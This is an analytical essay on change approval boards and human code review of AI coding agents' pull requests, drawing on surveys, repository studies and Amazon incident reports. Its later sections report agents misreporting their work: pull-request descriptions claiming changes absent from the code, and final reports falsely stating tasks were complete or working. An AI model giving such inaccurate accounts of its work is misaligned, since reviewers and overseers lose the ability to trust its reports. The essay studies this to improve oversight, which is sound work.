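Another reason to be cautious about the missing correlation with failures is that, in the 2014 survey, change failure rate did not correlate strongly with any specific practice. That included version control (the system that records every edit to the code) and automated testing, which few engineers would conclude is useless. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and organisations count failures differently, so the measure may have been too rough to detect any one practice's effect. The conclusion that a board is worse than nothing therefore rests on speed of delivery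 and recovery, since the surveys never showed that boards cause more failures.

Boards may also provide some of their benefit before they meet. An engineer who has to explain a rollback plan to strangers may realize they haven't made one. A company could measure this effect by counting the requests that authors withdraw or substantially rewrite between filing and decision. It might find that the benefit comes from the form, or from a colleague's comments on it, and that it could keep the ticket and drop the meeting.

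The finding on delay is much better supported. A change that is ready on Tuesday has to wait for a board that meets next Thursday, and respondents can report how long releases take more reliably than why they fail. The argument about larger releases also has support from outside the opinion surveys, because the FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. Firms that described more of their development as DevOps, an approach that joins development and operations and relies heavily on automation, had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA thought its sample too small for a firm conclusion. Team Topologies therefore goes further than the evidence when it takes the FCA's findings as an endorsement of DevOps.

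Nobody has shown a benefit from sending every change to a board. DORA and Forrester each looked for one separately and found none. Because board review delays changes, a company that wants to keep the practice should have to show evidence of a benefit from its own records. A rule that only high-risk changes need approval is easier to justify, because it was not associated with worse performance in the surveys.

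None of this is evidence against having a change process. In the FCA's review, firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones, though recent reorganisation could explain some of that gap. Forrester objects to citing *Accelerate* as proof that change management doesn't work, because the research was about whether approval should be centralised. The objection is mostly fair, although the survey did include teams with no approval process, and they performed well on its measures.

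### Tickets and sign-off for agents' changes

Amazon is the most prominent company in reports of new approval rules after incidents involving AI, and it disputes much of the coverage. In December 2025 a disruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending. The *Financial Times* linked the disruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

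Amazon added a safeguard it called "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A review each time an agent needs access to a live system would resemble a ticketed approval, but a single review before an engineer receives permanent access would not stop an agent from using that engineer's permissions later.

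The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a March 2026 *Financial Times* report that, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. Because Amazon denies the report, other firms can't rely on the rule as an established practice.

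Other reports also suggest a general tightening. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which the executive Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, relaying a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the most important systems. Engineers would have to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because rules for particular systems apply whether or not anyone used AI.

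A rule based on which system a change affects also seems to target risky changes better than one based on whether AI was involved. In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied because AI had not written any code, and a rule about AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had mentioned the advice. If the change affected a critical system, a system-based rule would have required two reviews either way, though the reviewers would still have needed to know that the wiki was out of date.

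Extra reviewers also can't help when people can bypass them. NDTV linked one of the Amazon outages to a change that skipped the formal approval process. Puppet and CircleCI found that respondents at firms with both heavy approvals and extensive automation often reported rubber-stamping, and said that teams regularly bypassed the procedure without consequences. At those firms, requiring tickets for agents' changes would do little unless the deployment system blocked any change without one. An agent with an engineer's full permissions can skip any approval step that the engineer could, and can do so many times a day.

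Agents may also weaken tickets by filling them in. An agent can write a justification, a risk analysis and a rollback plan in seconds, which would spare engineers most of the 81 steps at Morgan Stanley. But if writing the ticket made engineers think about what could go wrong, that benefit is lost when an agent writes it. In the customer table case, the agent would enter "no known dependencies" in the risk field, and the approver would see a complete and well-written request.

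An approver can reduce this problem by asking for results, such as the output of a rollback someone has run or the log of recent queries on the table, instead of descriptions.

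## What human code review catches, and what it misses

A code reviewer can examine the change itself instead of relying on someone's description of it. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers and testers at Microsoft review real changes in CodeFlow, the company's own review tool. CodeFlow showed them the list of changed files, the author's description, the other reviewers' progress and the diff, and let them comment on any part of the code. GitHub's pull requests work in much the same way.

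A diff usually shows deleted lines in red and added lines in green, with a little unchanged code around them. The reviewer works out what the change is for, then compares the code's old behavior with its new behavior. The reviewer often has to open files outside the diff to see what else uses the altered code. The reviewer comments on anything that looks wrong or unclear, the author answers or uploads a new version, and the exchange continues until the reviewer approves or someone abandons the change. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change is the key part of code review, and that the tools of the time met few of reviewers' needs in understanding it.

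Suppose an online shop's code refuses a return if `days > 30`, and a diff changes this to `days >= 30`. Any programmer can see that the shop will now refuse returns on day 30, but whether it should depends on the returns policy, which isn't in the diff. A reviewer doesn't need to know the policy to recognize division by zero as a fault. To notice that a new function duplicates an old one, the reviewer has to find the old one elsewhere in the repository. Searching the repository won't reveal uses of the data outside it, such as a finance report that reads the customer column.

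### What reviewers found before agents

Most research on code review dates from before 2022, when people wrote nearly all the code. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers at Microsoft, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for doing reviews, but only a small share of the comments were about defects, mostly small, low-level logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of changes and produced better solutions.

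Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, also concluded that most problems fixed during review concern evolvability, meaning how easily programmers can understand and change the code later. Typical examples are confusing names and overlong functions. Fixing these problems is worthwhile but does little to stop a faulty release.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in more recent records, covering 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025. Human reviewers started 123,393 of these conversations, about 95% of them about code written by people. In 25,673 conversations, the human reviewer proposed exact replacement code. Of these proposals, 79% were for code improvement and 2.4% were for defects. Defects probably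 make up a larger share of all comments, because a reviewer who finds a serious fault may describe it and leave the author to fix it.

Three Microsoft employees, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, argued in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that reviews often miss the functional problems that should block a change, even though reviewing is often the longest part of getting code integrated. They reported that only about 15% of review comments indicated a possible defect, let alone a blocking one.

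The blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, from Entropic Thoughts, correctly objects that this percentage is misleading because it describes what reviewers write about and isn't a detection rate. If a change has two faults and a reviewer writes 20 comments, two of which identify the faults, only 10% of the comments are about defects, but the reviewer has caught everything. If another reviewer writes two comments and finds one fault, half the comments are about defects, but the reviewer has missed the other fault. We therefore can't use the Microsoft figure to work out how many faults reviewers miss.

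Studies of later defects come closer to answering that question. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites McIntosh and colleagues (2016), who linked software quality after release to reviewers' participation and to review coverage, the share of changes that people review. Bavota and Russo (2015) describe research finding that parts of a program with high review coverage needed less fixing after release, but they considered the link between review and the introduction of bugs largely unexplored.

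These correlations may overstate the benefit of review, because a team that reviews every change probably tests more carefully too. They could also understate it if teams give their riskiest code the most attention, but Davila and Nunes found some evidence against this: files with earlier defects tended to go through few rounds of review. I expect review to prevent some defects, but these correlations can't be used to calculate how many. Because the link is with participation, companies also have little reason to expect the same benefit from approvals without discussion or close reading.

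Large changes are harder to review. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph argues that people are bad at catching bugs because they tire easily and can't reliably find faults they aren't looking for. Glyph cites research suggesting that reviewers can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines of code at a time. At that limit, a careful review of a 2,000-line change would take at least five sittings. Earlier research cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of a change, how widely its edits are scattered and how the author presents it all affect reviewers' workload and how well they detect defects.

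Reading speed also limits what reviewers can catch. A reviewer who approves an 800-line diff four minutes after opening it has spent at most 0.3 seconds per line on average, which is too little to follow unfamiliar code. A company can use these times to find reviews that were certainly too quick, but it can't assume the slower ones were careful, because the reviewer may have left the diff open while doing something else.

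### Experiments on reviewers' decisions

In an experiment, researchers know in advance which code is wrong, so they can count the mistakes that reviewers accept. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) gave each of 385 participants a set of changes to review. Each set included a proposed revision, which was replacement code that the participant could accept or reject. On sites such as GitHub, people can accept these suggestions with a single click. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, and took account of whether the revision was correct.

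Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported evidence that the label affected participants' decisions or changed the effect of complexity. The label could still have a small effect. But if a company wants reviewers to catch more faults, this result supports making changes simpler over requiring a label on every AI-written change.

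Earlier experiments on labels were smaller and had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one by Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), who recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students. The students accepted pull requests labelled as machine-written slightly less often, but the supposed author was an automated repair tool from before today's language models. In another, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 students check and repair code. Those who knew a language model had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. Repairing code may demand closer attention than deciding whether to approve it.

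More recently, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer security fixes they believe a human wrote. The researchers analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs and, for each one, chose between a patch written by GPT-4o and one written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participant that a human had written one of the two patches, and let them choose again.

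Participants switched to the other patch in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when the researchers attributed the chosen patch to a language model, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when they attributed it to a human. Students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched twice in each condition, but they made only 28 choices per condition, too few to rule out a moderate bias.

All eight patches in this experiment worked, so switching wasn't a mistake. The patches had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked them by hand. The results therefore show that the students preferred human work, but they don't measure how well the students could find faults. This may explain part of the apparent conflict with Singh and colleagues, who measured decisions about revisions that could be wrong. Rahman and colleagues surveyed stated attitudes instead, and 65% of their 239 practitioners said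 they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less.

Students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations for choosing a patch, while professionals did so in 27% and more often mentioned how easy the code was to understand. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because the researchers had said that both patches passed the relevant tests. Reviewers who see passing checks on a pull request may likewise assume that the code works and comment only on its style, even if no test covers the part that is wrong.

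There is a little evidence about what helps reviewers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises earlier controlled experiments, including one in which Khandelwal and colleagues added game-like features to a review tool. Across 915 reviews by 183 students, the features did not affect review quality. Hanam and colleagues gave reviewers an analysis of which other parts of the program a change could affect. Reviewers with this analysis worked quickly and found more bugs, but only 11 people took part. The second approach makes more sense to me because it gives reviewers information that the diff lacks. But it would have caught the finance report problem only if the analysis had covered the dashboard tool.

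### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests that records whether an agent or a person wrote each one. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests within repositories that had both. It counts a pull request as reviewed if it had at least one review comment from a person or an AI reviewer.

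| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests compared | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Reviewed | 71% | 65% |
| Of those reviewed: by AI only | 58% | 53% |
| Of those reviewed: by AI and people | 34% | 22% |
| Of those reviewed: by people only | 8% | 25% |
| Of all: any recorded human participation | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments that give an agent instructions | 26% | 2% |

People took part about equally often in agent-written and human-written pull requests, but about a quarter of their comments on the agent-written ones told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error or rerun the tests. Without those instructions and routine commands to other automated tools, Duma and colleagues' counts work out at about 1.4 human comments for each agent-written pull request in which a person took part, and 2.4 for each human-written one. They did not adjust for the size or difficulty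 of the changes, so the difference could have other causes.

A reviewer may also give an instruction after reading the code carefully. Duma and colleagues identified instructions mainly by looking for an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "update". If a reviewer found a security hole and wrote "Claude, fix the missing permission check", this method would probably count the comment as steering the agent. The remaining comments, which they call human review, include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as well as detailed criticism. So the 26% reflects how people talk to agents and may not show how closely they read the code.

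In a wider set of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular repositories, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had any recorded human participation. A human probably read some of the other 84%, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

The conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected also show that people review agents' code differently. Questions and other attempts to understand the code made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code, but 17% on agent-written code. In 33% of comments on agents' code and 12% on people's, reviewers gave a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness. This fits Duma and colleagues' finding about instructions. Reviewers may see less point in asking an agent why it did something, or agents' changes may be simpler and raise fewer questions.

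Human reviewers also exchanged 11.8% more comments per conversation over agents' code, though this raised the average only from 1.76 comments to about 1.97. Some of the extra comments had little to do with finding faults. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes to a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but later admitted that it couldn't create pull requests.

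Zhong and colleagues also report that a related code change followed the first stage of human comments in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code, but in only 17.5% of those about agent-written code. This gap largely reflects how the conversations are divided into stages, so it is not good evidence that agents ignore their reviewers. A human author's replies belong to the same stage as the reviewer's comments, so almost every conversation about human-written code ends at that stage. An agent's reply starts a new stage, and about two thirds of conversations about agent-written code continue past the first one. Of the third that ended at the first stage, roughly half led to a related change, much the same as for human-written code.

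Reviewers may be missing new functions in agents' code that do the same work as functions already in the repository. To look for this duplication, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), used a model to convert each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, then measured how close each new function came to its nearest existing match. They scored each pull request by its closest match, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, a ratio of 1.87.

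Duplicated functions cause trouble later, when a programmer fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other. They are also hard to see in a diff, which shows the new function without the old one. Huang and colleagues used a model to score the emotions in review comments and found more anger and disgust in reviews of human-written code than in reviews of agents' code. They suggest that agents' code looks plausible enough for reviewers to relax and overlook the duplication.

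The evidence for that explanation is thin. The duplication scores come from 617 pull requests in one repository, crewAI, while the emotion scores come from a larger set of Python projects. A calm comment can still ask the author to delete a duplicate, and people may be politer to software because they have no history of arguments with it. To test the explanation, someone would need to count how often reviewers of pull requests with duplicates pointed them out.

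### Why the repository studies disagree

Agarwal and colleagues report that studies of agents' pull requests contradict each other on basic questions, such as whether agents' changes are larger than people's and whether projects merge them more readily. Even studies that use the same dataset, AIDev, can reach different answers, because researchers have to decide which repositories to include, who counts as a human author and what counts as a review.

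The measured share of agents' pull requests that get reviewed depends heavily on which repositories are counted. Using the AIDev dataset, Duma and colleagues found reviews on 39% of agents' pull requests in the wider set and on 71% in repositories that also had human-written pull requests.

Pooling pull requests from different projects can reverse a comparison of merge rates. For example, a relaxed project might merge 90% of agents' pull requests and 95% of people's, while a strict one merges 40% and 50%. Agents do worse in both. But if agents and people each send 1,000 pull requests, and agents send 900 of theirs to the relaxed project while people send 900 of theirs to the strict one, the combined merge rate is 85% for agents and about 55% for people. A researcher who pooled the projects would conclude that maintainers prefer agents' work, although comparing rates within each project would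 suggest that they prefer people's.

Mislabeled data is another source of error. Duma and colleagues found that AIDev listed some ag ​ents' pull requests as human-written. They removed 1,044 from the human group, leaving 5,574 for their comparison. A study that kept them would partly be comparing agents with other agents. Some automated accounts are also recorded as ordinary users, so their comments can be mistaken for human review.

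It is also unclear whether a developer who tells an agent what to build and then checks the result counts as an independent reviewer. In a separate collection of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' pull requests receive independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author, as separation of duties calls for.

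Findings on review effort appear to conflict because the studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests, both in total and per changed line. Zhong and colleagues found longer conversations, but they measured only conversations that had already started. If reviewers comment on fewer parts of an agent's change but exchange more messages about each, total discussion can fall even as the average conversation gets longer.

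Results also depend on the date. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review, but by early 2026 that share had fallen towards the level for human-written ones, about 14%. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. These trends could both hold if more projects started to require a human reviewer while the reviewers themselves became less demanding. A company that tracked only the share of changes with a human reviewer would then believe its oversight was improving.

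### Comments and merges are poor measures of faults caught

Better data on comments and merges still wouldn't show how good the reviews were. A merged change counts the same toward the merge rate whether it was sound or the reviewer missed a fault. A rejected change may have been faulty, or the team may no longer have wanted the feature. Twenty comments could mean a bad change, a careful reviewer or an argument about naming, and a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave none.

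The useful measure of code review is the share of faults that reviewers catch, but this is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many faults there were. Researchers avoid this problem by using code with known faults. A company could do something similar by adding a few harmless faults to proposed changes and, before the merge, removing any that reviewers miss. Reviewers who know about the exercise may read more carefully than usual, so the results would probably overstate the share they normally catch.

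A company can also use its incidents to estimate how much review catches. Suppose reviewers stopped 30 serious faults in a year, and another 20 emerged after release in changes that people had reviewed. Review then caught at most 60% of the serious faults, since others may still be undiscovered. An engineer can check whether each of the 20 was visible in the diff. Smaller changes or more time might have helped reviewers catch the visible faults, but would not have helped with faults in another system, as with the finance report.

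## What reviewers no longer know about the changes they approve

A programmer who has just finished a change knows things that the diff doesn't contain, such as why the change exists, which other solutions failed and which parts are still doubtful. Reviewers need much of the same knowledge. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman et al.) cites earlier research in which reviewers relied on the reason for a change, its expected behaviour, its dependencies, the surrounding code and the tests. When this information was missing, reviewers became confused and reviews took longer. Context loss is the difference between what the author knew and what the reviewer can find out. It existed before agents, but agents add new causes of it.

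### A late reviewer and an absent author

People lose some of their knowledge of a change while it waits to be merged. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) covers 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Accepted changes whose descriptions matched the code took 16 hours on average to merge, from under six hours for OpenAI's Codex to about 70 for GitHub's Copilot. During the wait, other people alter the surrounding code, and the person who directed the agent starts to forget why they accepted a particular choice. An approval can also remain in place after the code the reviewer read has changed. Merge times don't show how much anyone forgot, or whether a quicker review would have caught more.

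Delay matters less if the reviewer can question the author. A colleague can usually explain a decision from last week, or admit it was a guess. An agent will answer too, but in a new session it has only the code and whatever records it can find, so it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice.

Fewer reviewers say they ask for clarification when AI wrote the change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 71% said they ask the author to clarify complicated logic in a human-written change, but for AI-written changes only 50% said they ask the person who prompted the AI. Among respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 30% mentioned unclear intent or understanding, and one wrote that "there's no author intent to appeal to". Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in GitHub conversations, where a smaller share of opening comments asked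 for an explanation on agents' code than on human-written code.

### What stays behind in the session

Reviewers never see most of what happens in an agent's session, including abandoned attempts and the user's corrections. According to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), a conventional agent-written pull request consists mostly of the diff and a description the agent wrote, and often leaves out how the agent produced the change.

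The developer's corrections may be the most useful part of the history behind a change. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions. When the agent's work departed from what the developer wanted and the session showed how this was resolved, the developer usually had to correct the agent explicitly. A reviewer who sees only the corrected code doesn't learn that the agent had misunderstood the task, so they have no reason to look for the same misunderstanding in the other files.

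In the customer table case, the agent decided that nobody used the column after searching only the repository. The session would have shown this, but the pull request described the column only as "unused", which sounds as if the agent had checked the whole company's systems. A reviewer who saw the search command might have asked about the dashboard tool.

### Descriptions that don't match the work

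Reviewers who can't see the agent's session depend on what the agent writes about its own change. Gong and colleagues estimated how often these descriptions fit the code. Their formula gives 40% of its weight to whether the file types a description mentions were among those changed, and the rest to whether its length suits the amount of code and its wording suits the kind of task. By this measure, 406 of the pull requests they studied, or 1.7%, had seriously mismatched descriptions.

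The true share is uncertain. When two of the researchers checked 600 pull requests by hand, the formula missed about 45% of the mismatches they found, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. The formula also can't test whether a claim is true. It would probably not flag a description that says a migration removes an unused column, even if the column is still in use, because the migration does remove it.

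The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45% of them, the agent claimed changes that the code didn't contain. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% consisted of generic or placeholder text.

For the four agents other than Copilot, projects merged most pull requests with seriously mismatched descriptions. Acceptance rates for these agents work out at about 62% for mismatched descriptions and 82% for the rest. Across all five agents the rates were 28% and 80%, which suggests that reviewers notice the problem, but much of that gap comes from Copilot. It produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only eight of those. Some may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

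*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 339 faulty claims from agents' reports, 69% of which overstated the success of the task. Some were miscounts. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from six to 14, when the folder held ten. In 16.5% of the claims, the agent had made a real edit or run a real check but treated it as proof of something else. An example would be citing passing tests as proof that nobody needs a column. Because the sample contains only faulty claims, these percentages don't show how often an agent's report is wrong.

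*AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares the agents' final reports with logs of what they did. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the logs. Reviewers can therefore take an agent's admission of a problem fairly seriously, and should spend their time checking claims that something works.

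Most agents' descriptions resemble the code they accompany. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used two models to measure how close descriptions were in meaning to the diff, and agents' descriptions scored slightly higher than people's on both (0.94 against 0.93, and 0.83 against 0.78). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single commits better than people did, but summarised whole pull requests less well. That weakness matters because many reviewers start with the summary. Neither result shows that the descriptions are accurate, because a description can name all the right functions and still be wrong about whether they work.

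### More files than a reviewer can keep in mind

Even an accurate description doesn't help a reviewer remember the first file while reading the twentieth. Working memory, the short-term storage people use while thinking, has a small capacity. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which reviewers' working memory correlated with how well they found "delocalized" defects, which they could see only by combining code from several places. For example, if one file changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars and another file still treats the result as dollars, each file looks correct by itself.

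The order of the files affects what reviewers notice. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically by default, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites an experiment in which 106 participants were more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. The researchers also examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file's odds of receiving a comment in a 20-file change are about 40% of what they would be in a 10-file change.

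Files shown later were also slightly more likely to need a bug fix afterwards (61.5% of files in 30th position, compared with 56.7% in first). This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because only large pull requests have a 30th file, and alphabetical order tends to put particular kinds of code near the end. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, which is another reason not to treat the number of comments as a measure of faults caught.

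When an agent makes a large change, the reviewer may also have nobody to ask about it. A person who edits 40 files spends hours on them and remembers some of what they did, but an agent can edit 40 files in a few minutes without anyone having considered them all together.

### What reviewers say they require

In a survey published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked each respondent the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 61.1% said they required more evidence for the AI-written ones, 27.6% about the same, and 11.3% less.

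A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), asked respondents which of eight kinds of change they would accept without further explanation, assuming that the automated checks had passed. The share who were likely to accept a change fell most for refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, when an AI agent rather than a person had written it. Even for documentation, the share fell from 85% to 67%. For security-sensitive code, it was only 8% when a person had written the change and 5% when an agent had.

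| Share of respondents who... | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Most often approve after reasoning through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Most often approve because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block approval if a doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
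| Would probably accept a refactor without more explanation | 52.3% | 19.7% |

The result for refactors makes sense, because "nothing has changed" is a claim about everything the code does, and the tests may cover only part of it. A reviewer might accept that claim from a colleague whose knowledge of the system they trust. In the first paper, 72.5% of respondents said an author's familiarity with the relevant part of the system affected their trust, while 44.1% said the same about the familiarity of the person who prompted an AI.

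The two papers are almost certainly based on the same respondents. Both started with 261 responses and kept 239 from 31 countries, and the respondents' experience and nationalities match exactly. So the second paper adds detail to the first but doesn't independently confirm it.

All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody observed the respondents reviewing code. The question about human-written changes always came first, on the same page, so the contrast may have encouraged stricter answers about AI-written changes. The companion paper's question about AI-written changes also asked specifically about *human* explanation, and the paper treats the differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship. Recorded reviews look less strict than these answers, since Duma and colleagues found no recorded human participation in most agents' pull requests, though their data is older than the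 survey.

If reviewers do behave as they say, relying on their own reasoning protects them from weak tests written by the agent that made the change, but it also limits the review to the cases they think of. A careful reviewer of the customer table change might consider old copies of the application, failed migrations and missing backups, then approve it because the finance report never occurred to them. Higher standards make up for missing information only if they lead the reviewer to find it.

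### Does anyone need to understand the whole codebase?

A team can lose its understanding of the whole codebase as well as of single changes. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how a system fits together as a side effect of reading each other's diffs. This worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it.

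In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, Wang (2026) says that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and relies on several stages of automated review. When that person is the author, no colleague learns anything from reading the diff, although the post lists shared understanding of the codebase as one of code review's two jobs.

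The dispute is about the post's further statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, meaning an understanding of how all the parts fit together, as reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary, quotes the team as adding "we don't think anyone needs to".

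The case for this view is that engineers can ask Claude to explain whichever part of the code matters at the moment. Many teams already understand their code only partially, as claudenews concedes, and programmers on large systems have long relied on colleagues and documents for the rest. The team can also point out that its merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests that teams may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. If learning a system was only ever a side effect of reading diffs, a team could replace that reading with a method designed to teach the system.

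claudenews objects that managing without a complete model most of the time is different from never needing one. The same model also writes the code and explains it, so the team needs a way to detect confident but wrong explanations, and the commentary finds no convincing account of one. It points to an example in which a model gave a neat answer about closing an issue, and the answer was wrong in a way that mattered to users. InfoQ draws attention to a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and to an AI reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change. These examples come from the team's own post, so they show candour as well as trouble. They don't show how often such things happen.

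The word "complete" makes the statement easy to defend, because probably nobody has a complete model of any large codebase. It is more useful to ask whether, for each important part, somebody could tell if Claude's explanation was wrong. The fall in reverts doesn't show that they could, because four months is a short time for a loss of expertise to have visible effects. The loss would be more likely to show up in a difficult outage, when engineers have to choose between several plausible explanations.

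The model's explanation of a change is also limited to what the model can access, which in the customer table case would leave out the finance report. People pick up that kind of knowledge by working with the finance department. A team could test its understanding by asking engineers to predict what a proposed change will affect before they consult the model, then checking the predictions after release. If the predictions got worse from one quarter to the next, the team would know its understanding was declining before an outage made that clear.

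### Giving reviewers the context back

The most direct remedy is to attach the agent's session record to the pull request. *Information Needs in Code Review* calls this "trajectory-enriched code review" and matches what reviewers want to know with evidence in the record. The log of commands deserves more trust than the agent's account of them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* likewise distinguishes plans and reports, which the agent wrote, from the log, which shows what it executed.

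*AgentSWE* provides some evidence that this could work, since its researchers found the nine false reports by comparing them with such records. But they were looking for contradictions, and a reviewer with 20 minutes may not read dozens of commands. A short list that links each claim to the command behind it would be easier to use. For example, the claim that the customer table is "unused" would link to a search of one repository. Someone would still have to check that the links are right, especially if an agent made the list.

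A statement of intent takes less work. It was the most popular aid in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, where 70% of respondents chose it for human-written changes and 48% for AI-written ones. The lower figure may reflect doubts about who writes the statement. In the companion paper, respondents' most common reason for putting off review of an AI-written change was a vague or generic AI-generated description (65%). The original request to the agent is a better source because it records what a person wanted before the agent did anything. In the customer table case, it would have shown that the user already believed the column was unused and that the agent had started from that belief.

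Smaller changes ease the load on working memory, but the evidence doesn't support making them as small as possible. In data collected by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, files in pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and both very small and very large pull requests did worse. They suggest that a tiny change may not give the reviewer enough context. It may also be that people often make tiny changes to code that is already troublesome. Splitting a change can also hide its purpose. GitLab's three-release method for dropping a column produces three simple diffs, and each reviewer could reasonably assume that another had asked who uses the data. Each part should therefore state the overall aim.

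Tools could also show files in a better order. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by the same researchers, only 10% considered alphabetical order the best, and 66% wanted related files grouped together or an order they could customise. The experiment with 106 participants suggests that putting the riskiest file first may help, though reviewers may then pay less attention to the files that move down the list.

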